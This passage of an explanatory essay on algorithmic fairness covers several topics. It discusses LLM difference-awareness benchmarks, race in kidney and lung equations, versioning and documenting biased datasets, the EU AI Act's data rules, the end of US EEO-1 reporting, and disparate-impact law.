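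The descriptive results are the more convincing evidence of harm, since a model that stops stating a true fact has plainly got worse. The normative results show harm only if the reader accepts the test's values. In the affirmative-action benchmark, the answer scored as correct favours a minority group if it is underrepresented in a well-paid job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would consider "no additional effort" the correct answer and could see a lower score as an improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such disagreement and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose. They also note that the tests are multiple choice and largely reflect American or Western norms.

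### What newer models do

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models on the four normative benchmarks. They suspected that models can recognize when groups should be treated differently but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Their remedy has the model first decide whether group membership matters in the situation, then answer the question. This produced the highest difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

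Their detailed results are less encouraging. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did on affirmative action. The middle column can be calculated from the other two because each benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of question.

| Method | Right when groups differ | Right when groups are alike | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 77% | 44% | 60% |
| Asked again, with debiasing instructions | 25% | 91% | 58% |
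| Two steps | 90% | 14% | 52% |
| Two steps, with the first answer supplied | 92% | 80% | 86% |

The second row averages three prompts, one of which only repeats the question. Asking again made the model treat groups alike much more often, whether or not it should. The two-step method had the opposite effect. Neither made the model better at telling when to treat groups alike and when to treat them differently, and both slightly lowered overall accuracy. The model did well when the researchers supplied the correct first answer, so its main difficulty here was recognising when a difference matters. But supplying that answer made little difference to most models on the benchmarks about harmful assumptions and offensive phrases.

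Debiasing instructions don't always have this effect. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 improved from 13% to 49% on offensive phrases when asked again, while still treating groups alike on almost all the questions where it should. The experiment also allowed only one-letter answers, so its results may understate what a model can do when it can reason first.

Scores of this kind depend partly on how the questions are formatted. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, changing only details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. On affirmative action, GPT-5.5's difference awareness ranged from 70% to 88%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 76% to 97%, and the older Gemma 2 9B's from 2% to 83%. A difference of ten points between two models may therefore mean very little.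 Formatting alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.6's fall from 77% to 25%, which is well outside the range for GPT-5.5.

Instructing a model to ignore race or gender may also fail to remove bias. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked two models to make decisions about people and told them in various ways to disregard race and gender. Both models remained biased in favour of Black people. The instructions mostly reduced bias, but in some cases a model that had favoured a group became biased against it. The models' answers also moved further from those they gave when they had no information about race or gender. A developer who wants a decision to ignore race should therefore remove it from the file before the model reads it, rather than rely on an instruction to disregard it.

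### Race in kidney and lung tests

Doctors have had to decide whether to remove race from equations that affect millions of patients. One uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A version that US laboratories adopted widely after 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the studies behind it, Black participants had on average more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

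The multiplier could delay treatment. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). If the rest of the equation gave 18, a white patient would qualify, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would not, because the multiplier would raise the estimate to 20.9 (18 × 1.159).

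In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker, Eneanya and colleagues compared estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median errors in the same units:

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
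| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier would have roughly doubled the size of the error for Black patients and reversed its direction. Refitting the whole equation instead spread the error across all patients. The 2021 equation is about as accurate as the 2009 one for Black patients and less accurate for other patients, so removing race made the equation worse by a purely statistical standard.

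The direction of an error matters as well as its size. An estimate of kidney function that is too high can hide disease and delay a transplant, so Black patients gained earlier access to care. They may also be harmed, because an estimate that is too low can rule out a healthy kidney donor or lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of a drug. Other patients now face a greater risk of late diagnosis.

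From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to find Black patients on the kidney waiting list who would have qualified earlier without the old equation, and to credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 people had received credit, averaging about two years. Because kidneys are scarce, some other patients will have waited longer as a result, although they had benefited from the earlier delays.

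Inker and colleagues also found that equations using both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between the groups. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, and it depends less on muscle than creatinine does. In Danks and London's terms, race had served as a stand-in for something harder to measure, and a second blood test made it largely unnecessary. Laboratories don't run the cystatin C test for every patient because it costs more.

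In a lung test, a doctor measures how much air a patient can blow out and compares the result with what is normal for someone of that age, sex and height. Older equations also set a lower norm for Black patients. A patient who blows out 3 litres reaches 75% of a 4-litre norm but 86% of a 3.5-litre norm, so the choice of norm can determine whether the same lungs look damaged or healthy.

Black Americans have lower lung function readings on average, and in that sense the separate norm was accurate. But pollution, poverty and poor healthcare can all reduce lung function. If they explain part of the gap, the separate norm classes the resulting damage as normal for Black people.

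Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated what would happen if the United States switched to a single norm:

- About 12.5 million people would have their breathing reclassified as impaired or not impaired.
- Diagnoses of one broad type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people.
- Disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.
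- About 2.3 million people would gain or lose eligibility for jobs that require healthy lungs.

A Black firefighter might therefore get a diagnosis sooner and lose their job because of it. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well, so the choice between them depends mainly on who should get the benefits and burdens of a diagnosis.

These cases don't support a general rule for or against using race in medicine. Adding race helped Black patients in the cancer study because it corrected for poor data. In the kidney equation it made some Black patients wait longer for a transplant, and in the lung equation it may have hidden the effects of poor living conditions.

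### When to drop the system

Debiasing a system assumes that somebody should be using it. Balayn and Gürses object to this assumption in *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights organisations. They argue that policymakers who treat discrimination as a matter of biased data turn a social and political problem into a design problem. In their view, this lets technology companies define the problem and sell the solution, while the discussion leaves out who gains power from a system and whether anyone needs it.

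*A Mulching Proposal*, a 2019 satirical paper by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, illustrates how a system can be just as monstrous after its bias is removed. In it, an imaginary company uses an algorithm to choose old people to grind into food. The paper then makes the process fair between groups, accountable and transparent.

Real cases are less clear, but some have the same structure. If a government uses face recognition to track peaceful protesters, and the program often fails on dark-skinned faces, fixing that bias lets the government track more people. The program does work badly for some groups, but the main objection is to tracking the protesters at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council similarly objected to Smart Check itself, and the city responded by removing age and some other variables.

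If an organization drops a system, somebody will still have to make the decisions, and may be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. The case for dropping a system is therefore strongest when the activity it supports is objectionable or unnecessary. When the activity has to continue, as with diagnosing kidney disease, a critic of the model needs to show that the alternative is better.

### Telling the situations apart

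Someone who finds a bias can work through these questions in order:

1. Would the use be acceptable if the system made no mistakes and treated every group alike? If not, debiasing misses the point and the system should go.
2. Is the pattern true of the thing that matters, or only of the records? If only of the records, a better measure or sample may improve both accuracy and fairness.
3. Is the system meant to describe something or to decide how to treat someone? A description should normally keep a true pattern. A decision needs a further reason for acting on it.
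4. Will acting on the pattern help to preserve it? If so, its accuracy is a weaker defence.
5. Who gains and who loses under each version, including the version without the system?

Speech recognition passes the first question, and its task is to describe, so it should write down a sexist sentence unchanged. Gemini's pictures of soldiers also had to describe something, but when a user asked for "a doctor", Google could choose whom to show. The jobs website's figures were true, but it should not have used them to choose its audience because that kept women from applying. The health algorithm fails the second question, and predicting illness instead of cost largely fixes it.

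The last question applies to the kidney equation. The equation's purpose is sound, the difference in creatinine is real, and removing race from the equation helps some patients at the expense of others. The second blood test reduces that conflict, but a hospital that can't afford it for everyone still has to choose whose errors to tolerate.

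## Should biased data be corrected, or kept and documented?

Developers who correct biased data should usually correct a copy and keep the original. The original shows what people did in the past, and without it nobody can check or undo the correction. The main exceptions concern privacy, because some records are too sensitive to keep for long and a few are illegal to keep at all.

### What overwriting destroys

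In the earlier example of massaging, an employer changed the recorded outcomes of ten men and ten women to give both groups the same favourable rate. If the employer saves the new file over the old one, its records show men and women doing equally well. A woman who sues for discrimination can't use them to show that the employer favoured men. They may even list a favourable outcome for her that she never got.

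An auditor can't check the correction either, because the new file doesn't show which 20 outcomes were changed. If the employer later learns that only one department had treated women unfairly, it can't restore the other departments' accurate outcomes.

Overwriting data also commits later users to the definition of fairness behind the change, in this case demographic parity. Anyone who later wants to compare men and women with the same experience, or to check a model's error rates, would need the real outcomes.

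### Correcting a copy

The alternative is to treat a correction as a new version, as programmers do with software:

1. Save the original file, make it read-only and note where it came from.
2. State which standard the data depart from and what evidence shows this.
3. Make the corrected version with a program, so that someone else can run it and get the same result.
4. Log every change with the old value, the new value and the reason.
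5. Record which version trained each model and which version tested it.

The employer's log might contain these two invented entries:

| Applicant | Original rating | New rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Unsuitable | Suitable | Two assessors who did not know her sex both rated her suitable |
| 42 | Suitable | Unsuitable | Borderline case, switched to equalize the rates for men and women |

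The change to applicant 17's rating corrects a probable mistake. The log records that nobody has found an error in applicant 42's original rating, so a later user who rejects demographic parity can restore it while keeping the correction for applicant 17.

Reweighing is easier to undo because it leaves the records unchanged and stores the correction in a separate column of weights. Sometimes only a column's name needs correcting. If a column of assessors' opinions is headed "suitable", a developer may mistake it for a fact about the applicants. The heading "assessor's rating" would be accurate even if the assessors were biased.

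Keeping both versions also helps when a correction has unexpected results. For instance, Amsterdam could test its original and reweighted fraud models on the same applications only if it had kept what it needed to run both.

### What the documents contain

A log records changes to the data, but a developer also needs to know how the data came about. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what it should not be used for. They also state whether they saved the raw data as well as the cleaned version. A datasheet for arrest records could note that officers patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily, which a developer could not work out from the records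 alone.

In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* for collections of text and speech. A data statement describes whose language the collection contains and who labelled it. The labellers matter because they may misread people unlike themselves. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that people were less likely to label a tweet offensive when told that its author was probably writing in African American English.

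*Model cards*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a trained model instead of its data. They list the model's intended use and its test results for different groups and combinations of groups. The sample card for a smile detector showed that its reports of a smile were wrong especially often for older men. Separate figures for men and for older people could have hidden this.

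IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from an international association of engineers, calls for organisations to keep a *bias profile* for a system from its design to its retirement. The profile records who the system may affect, which biases the organisation considered, and what it decided to do about them. It can therefore show that a bias was a deliberate choice, or that nobody considered it.

All of these documents consist largely of written answers. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, propose a numerical *Data Bias Profile*, partly to help companies meet the EU AI Act's vague requirements on bias. It covers three problems:

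- For underrepresentation, it subtracts the disadvantaged group's share of the data from the advantaged group's. A dataset that is 80% male and 20% female scores 0.6.
- For proxies, it measures how well a model can work out the protected attribute from the other features. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the features give it away completely.
- For label bias, it compares how well a model can tell favourable from unfavourable outcomes within and across the groups.

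The researchers also tested how much these problems matter. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, then measured the gap between the groups in the share of favourable outcomes that a model correctly predicted. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points:

| Data and groups | Nobody removed | 80% removed | Everyone removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 9 | 21 |
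| COMPAS, white and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Chest images, men and women | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Skin images, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 |

Removing most of a group from the data often had little effect on the gap, but the gap grew in every experiment when the researchers changed favourable outcomes in that group to unfavourable ones. Experiments by Legast and colleagues suggested the same. A datasheet that lists only the number of people in each group could therefore reassure readers while omitting the main problem.

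These results don't show that representation is unimportant. Ceccon and colleagues treated the existing records as correct in their tests, so any label bias already in the COMPAS data remained. Their profile has the same limitation because it uses no outside information. It may help a developer decide where to look, but confirming label bias usually takes other evidence.

### Do people complete and read them?

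Developers often leave out the parts of these documents that are most relevant to bias. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Most cards described the model's training, but fewer than one in five had a section on its limitations. In a related study of 7,433 dataset cards, 86% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on what to consider before using the data had the least text.

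Part of the reason is that documentation is hard to fit into a developer's day. Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company in 2022 and found that they improvised their data documentation, usually to meet immediate needs. The practitioners also had trouble seeing how the documentation questions related to responsible AI. They wanted documentation built into the tools they already used and automated where possible.

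There is some evidence that engineers read good documentation when they have it. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they worked. Eleven of them also got a datasheet. They referred to it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the other twelve. The study is small, and it can't show whether the engineers would act on their concerns at work, where they have deadlines and managers.

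There is better evidence that published test results lead companies to act. After researchers reported in 2018 that three companies' programs often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women, all three released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that the error rates for these women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The three companies may have improved for other reasons too, but they faced public embarrassment over a specific number, which people who write model cards seldom do.

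### What archives do with offensive descriptions

Archivists have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Their catalogues contain racist and colonial terms. Removing these terms can hide how earlier institutions described people, but leaving them without comment can insult readers and suggest that the archive still approves of the language.

Many archivists distinguish the words of the original document from the words of the catalogue. For example, they keep an offensive title that a photographer gave an album, but make clear that the title is the photographer's and add an explanation. They can replace an offensive description written by an earlier archivist and keep the old version on file. Archives for Black Lives in Philadelphia, a group of archivists, recommended in 2019 that archives tell readers about such revisions and preserve earlier versions of their catalogues. Software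 from DE-BIAS, a European project, finds potentially harmful terms in catalogues and links them to explanations of why they are a problem, without changing the entries.

Eun Seo Jo and Gebru argued in *Lessons from Archives* (2020) that people who collect data for machine learning should learn from archivists' more careful methods of selecting and describing material. But while archival practice is a good reason to preserve an offensive record, it is not a reason to train a model on it. A person who reads a slur in an old catalogue entry also sees the note explaining it, but a model trained on the entry may learn the slur and ignore the note.

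### Two altered datasets

The Boston housing data, a small dataset that teachers used for decades, show how an alteration can destroy information. The economists David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld published the data in 1978 in a study of how much people would pay for cleaner air. For each of 506 districts they had the share of Black residents, *b*, but the dataset contains a different number:

B = 1000 × (b − 0.63)²

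They used this formula because they assumed that house prices fell as a district's Black population grew, then rose again once it became large enough. The formula can give two very different districts the same value. For example, B is 136.9 whether 26% of residents are Black (1000 × (−0.37)²) or all of them are (1000 × 0.37²). A researcher who doubts the assumption can't always recover the true share from the dataset and has to go back to the census, which kept the original figures.

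Scikit-learn, a popular free software library, removed the dataset in 2022. In an error message, its developers explained the ethical problem, suggested other housing data, and told anyone who wanted to study or teach the problem how to get the original. Students no longer came across the data by default, but it remained available as evidence.

The ImageNet case left more people unhappy. The full collection, which is much larger than the 1.2 million pictures described earlier, sorted photographs of people into 2,832 categories, including racial and sexual slurs. In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford drew attention to these categories with a website that showed visitors how a model trained on them would label their faces. ImageNet's creators then announced that they were removing 1,593 categories they judged offensive or sensitive, along with about 600,000 pictures.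 They also found that only 158 of the remaining categories described something a photograph could reliably show.

Paglen and Crawford argued in *Excavating AI* (2019) that the disappearance of such datasets erases part of the history of AI and stops researchers from tracing how the same labels spread into other systems. They had a point, since a model keeps what it learned even after its training data disappear. But the people in the photographs had not agreed to have their pictures labeled with a slur, and the evidence can be preserved without public access. An archive could keep the pictures for approved researchers and publish only the list of removed categories.

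### The case against keeping everything

Preserving the original data means keeping information about people who may want it deleted. Microsoft compiled its MS-Celeb-1M dataset from about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people without asking them. For these people, a careful record of how the company collected the photographs is no substitute for deletion. Even totals can be dangerous, as in 1942, when the US Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood counts that helped the army round up Japanese Americans.

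Some material is illegal to keep in an archive, even for a good reason. In 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned pictures. LAION, which made the list, withdrew it and in 2024 released a new version without 2,236 suspect links. Other developers could make the same correction by deleting the entries in their own copies that were missing from the new version, so LAION didn't need to keep the harmful links available.

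People may also keep using a biased original because it is convenient, and a warning label does little to stop them if the file is still easy to download. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, but Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found in 2021 that researchers were still using copies of it and datasets made from it. They argued in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that creators should look after a dataset throughout its life and explain when and why they withdraw it.

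Documentation can also become an excuse for doing nothing. A perfect datasheet for the health algorithm described earlier would not by itself have got any Black patient extra care. Documenting a bias is enough only if someone with the power to change the system reads the documentation and acts on it.

Records used to make decisions about individuals also need to be corrected. If a defendant's file includes an arrest that belongs to someone else with the same name, the court should remove the arrest rather than add a note to it. If the court needs a history of the error, it should keep that where the judge won't see it. For most datasets, a fair compromise is to use the corrected version, restrict the original to auditors and researchers, and set a date for deciding whether to delete the original.

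### Why measuring bias needs protected attributes

Privacy conflicts with fairness most directly over protected attributes, because a lender that doesn't know who belongs to which group can't compare how it treats the groups. McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners and people in related roles in 2021 and found that legal limits, company policy and doubts about data quality often kept them from getting data on protected attributes.

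A lender can guess the attribute from names and addresses, but wrong guesses distort the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose it approves 60% of 1,000 applicants from group *a* and 40% of 1,000 from group *b*, and it guesses wrong for one in five people in each group, among both approved and rejected applicants. The people it assigns to group *a* are then 800 real members, 480 of them approved, and 200 members of group *b*, 80 of them approved. Their approval rate is 56%, and the rate for the other group is 44%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of the real 20. In practice, the guesses may be less accurate for some people than for others, which can make a gap look larger instead of smaller.

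Asking people directly is more accurate, but they may reasonably fear how an organisation will use their answers, especially after cases like the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. An organisation can reduce the risk of misuse by giving the answers to a separate team that tests the model and never sees individual applications.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 10* says data must be relevant, representative and error-free, but the article itself requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Companies that develop these systems must look for biases likely to cause harm or unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to prevent and reduce them. They must also manage "data collection processes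 and the origin of data", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 10*. These requirements will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act doesn't specify whether a developer should correct the original data or a copy. It does require technical documentation describing where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them, and an annex uses the word "datasheets". Developers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and the system's operating logs for at least six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this year's amendment to the Act simplifies the documentation for small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies.

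The ten-year duty covers only the description of the data. Regulators can demand to see a system's training data, but that doesn't help if the developer no longer has them.

For the most sensitive data, the Act requires deletion. EU privacy law gives special protection to information about, for example, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the amendment, inserts a new Article 4a that lets developers of high-risk systems use this information to find and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary, under these conditions:

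- Other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be enough.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- Nobody outside the organisation gets the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
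- The developer records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The original Act gave a similar permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI, but does not oblige them to look for bias. The European Union explains that users can cause bias too, and that scoring tools for permits or licences can shut some groups out of public services. The National Law Review reported that EU data protection bodies urged in January 2026 that any extension remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the strict necessity test.

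Deleting sensitive data makes it harder to check a correction later. Article 4a doesn't specify how a developer can know that it has corrected a bias, and Amsterdam's model seemed corrected until the city used it on new applicants. A developer that discovered such a problem after deleting its sensitive data would have to collect the data again and provide a new justification.

The deletion rule also affects versioned correction. In the earlier reweighing example, each combination of sex and outcome had its own weight, so anyone with the weights can work out each person's sex. If the attribute were ethnicity, a developer that deleted the ethnicity column but kept the weights would still have everyone's ethnicity on file. It could keep the formula and the total for each group instead, but then nobody could retrain exactly the same model.

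### The end of US workforce reports

The EU has made it easier to use protected attributes to look for bias, but the US government has stopped requiring employers to report them. On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination, voted 2–1 to end a reporting requirement dating from 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees had to file an annual form, the EEO-1. The form gave the number of workers of each sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The new rule also ends similar reports from unions, state and local governments and public schools (*Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex*, Claims Journal, 2026).

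The form's history shows why datasets need documentation. According to the commission's proposal (Federal Register, 2026), for nearly a decade the form counted only four minority groups and did not track other workers by race. In 2005 the commission announced that employers should preferably ask workers their race instead of judging it by sight. A researcher who compared figures from before and after that change, unaware of it, could mistake its effect for a change in the workforce.

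The commission argues that the reports may themselves cause discrimination by encouraging employers to favour some groups in order to improve their numbers. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR (*Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026) that some companies had used the data in ways that hurt white people and men, for example by paying managers to meet diversity targets. The commission also thinks it may be unconstitutional to collect racial data from every large employer when none has been accused of anything.

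Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the vote against the rule, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." The reports seldom proved discrimination, but NPR notes they were often among the first things investigators looked at. A former general counsel of the commission said investigators could quickly see from them which employers to focus on.

Lucas's concern about misuse is a reason to control who sees the data and how they use it. It is a weaker reason to stop collecting the data, because an employer can favour one group without it, and the data may help reveal that favouritism. This applies equally to discrimination against white people and men.

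The commission can still demand records when it investigates a particular employer, but that power is less useful if the employer never collected them. The July proposal also covered the rules that made employers keep the information needed for the reports, though it would not have ended a broader duty in federal law to "make and keep such records", according to Carrier Management (2026). California, Illinois and Massachusetts have their own reporting rules, and business groups told the commission that many companies plan to keep collecting the data to help them comply with discrimination law.

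The forms counted employees, not applicants, so they could not show whether a hiring model rejected women more often than equally qualified men. An employer that wants to know this still has to ask applicants their sex and store the answers separately from the model's input data.

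## What does the law say counts as fair?

An employer whose hiring model rejects women more often than men has not necessarily broken the law. US and EU discrimination law both ban treating people worse because of a protected attribute, and both restrict neutral practices that harm one group more than others. Neither uses equalized odds, predictive parity or any other fairness metric as its test. Judges ask why the employer uses a practice and whether something less harmful would work as well. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the US rules on neutral practices are unconstitutional as the government has applied them, so part of this law is now in dispute.

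### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer refuses to hire women. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others, whatever the intent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, originally banned only discrimination "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

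Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the work. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against it because it thought Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not just the motives.

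The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection is narrower than Title VII. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law doesn't violate that guarantee merely because it affects one race more than another. A defendant who challenged a court's use of COMPAS on equal protection grounds would therefore need evidence of a discriminatory purpose beyond the gap in false positive rates.

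Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer has to justify the practice as related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

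Suppose a program screens out applicants with employment gaps, and this excludes more women than men. The employer might defend it with evidence that people without gaps do the job better. A rejected applicant could answer that a short skills test predicts performance equally well and excludes fewer women. A developer who looks for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups is in effect carrying out the third step in advance.

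### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. They contain a rule of thumb for the first step. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact. Here is an invented case:

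| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Selected for interview | 100 | 35 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |

The ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, so the employer falls short. If it had selected 40 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

The rule is a looser version of demographic parity and does not depend on error rates. The lender in earlier sections wrongly refused 20% of good payers in each group, but approved 50% of group *a* and 68% of group *b*. An employer with those selection rates would have a ratio of 0.74 and fail the rule, even if its error rates were equal.

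The ratio can also mislead. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.80 threshold, yet women fail five times as often. In a small firm that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count against the employer if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on few people. Failing the rule isn't illegal in itself, since the employer can still justify the practice.

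### When fixing one kind of discrimination causes the other

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, set exams for firefighters who wanted promotion. The pass rates were:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

The pass rate for each minority group was less than 60% of the white rate. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results. A group of firefighters who had passed, all but one of them white, then sued for disparate treatment.

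In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that an employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The pass rates did not provide that basis, because the city would have lost a disparate-impact case only if the exams were unrelated to the job or it had refused an equally good alternative, and it had no strong evidence of either.

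*Ricci* makes it risky to adjust results after seeing which groups did well. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 had already gone further by banning employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This probably covers a score from a hiring model. If so, US employers can't use a separate cut-off for each group, which was the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

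Changes made before a system is used are legally safer. The Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. The law professor Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that this allows an algorithm to be revised for future applicants. New Haven's firefighters had studied for months and lost results they had already earned, but no applicant loses a result if a developer drops a feature or chooses a better outcome to predict before anyone applies.

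Reweighing is harder to classify. The developer uses each past applicant's sex to set the weights, but the finished model applies the same rule to everyone and might not use sex. Timing can also be unclear, because companies update models while they are in use. Applying a new version to new applicants resembles redesigning an exam, whereas rescoring people who have already passed looks more like what New Haven did.

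### The Justice Department's opinion

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) at the request of the EEOC's chair. The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent.

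The Office of Legal Counsel's argument is mainly about incentives. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so almost any employer could face a claim. Defending a requirement is expensive and uncertain, and an employer can avoid the risk by making its numbers match across groups. The office therefore thinks the guidelines press employers to make decisions based on race. Since the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, it also forbids the government to make employers do so on its behalf. New Haven is the main example.

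The opinion proposes to keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting hidden intent. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting rights. It makes three corrections to the EEOC's approach:

- *Business necessity*: an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be related to the job.
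- *Causation*: the person suing must show that the specific practice caused the gap, rather than some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
- *Alternatives*: the person suing must prove that another practice would cause less disparate impact and work just as well, taking cost into account. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

These corrections would make biased hiring models much harder to challenge. Suppose an employer trains a model on assessors' ratings without realising that the assessors marked women down. The model's scores have a plausible connection to the job, and nothing suggests that the employer meant to exclude women. A rejected applicant would probably need the employer's data to prove that a fairer model would work as well. Causation might be easier to prove, because Title VII lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if nobody can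 separate its parts.

The opinion also raises doubts about debiasing because it describes even race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, this could cover a developer who removes a feature because it lowers Black applicants' scores. This reading is hard to reconcile with the third step of the statutory test, under which an employer can lose for refusing a less harmful alternative. It also seems to go further than *Ricci*, which allowed employers to consider racial fairness when designing a test.

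### The replies

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson published a direct reply, which Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII doesn't require racial proportionality, since an employer whose practice produces unequal results can justify that practice. They also object that the Justice Department ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions applying disparate impact doctrine and gives no evidence that the law forces employers to discriminate.

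In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, responded to the federal government's wider campaign against disparate impact. They call disparate-impact liability "a longstanding, constitutional tool" and say that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. They argue that the doctrine exposes disguised intent to discriminate and also removes unfair, unnecessary barriers, even if nobody intended them.

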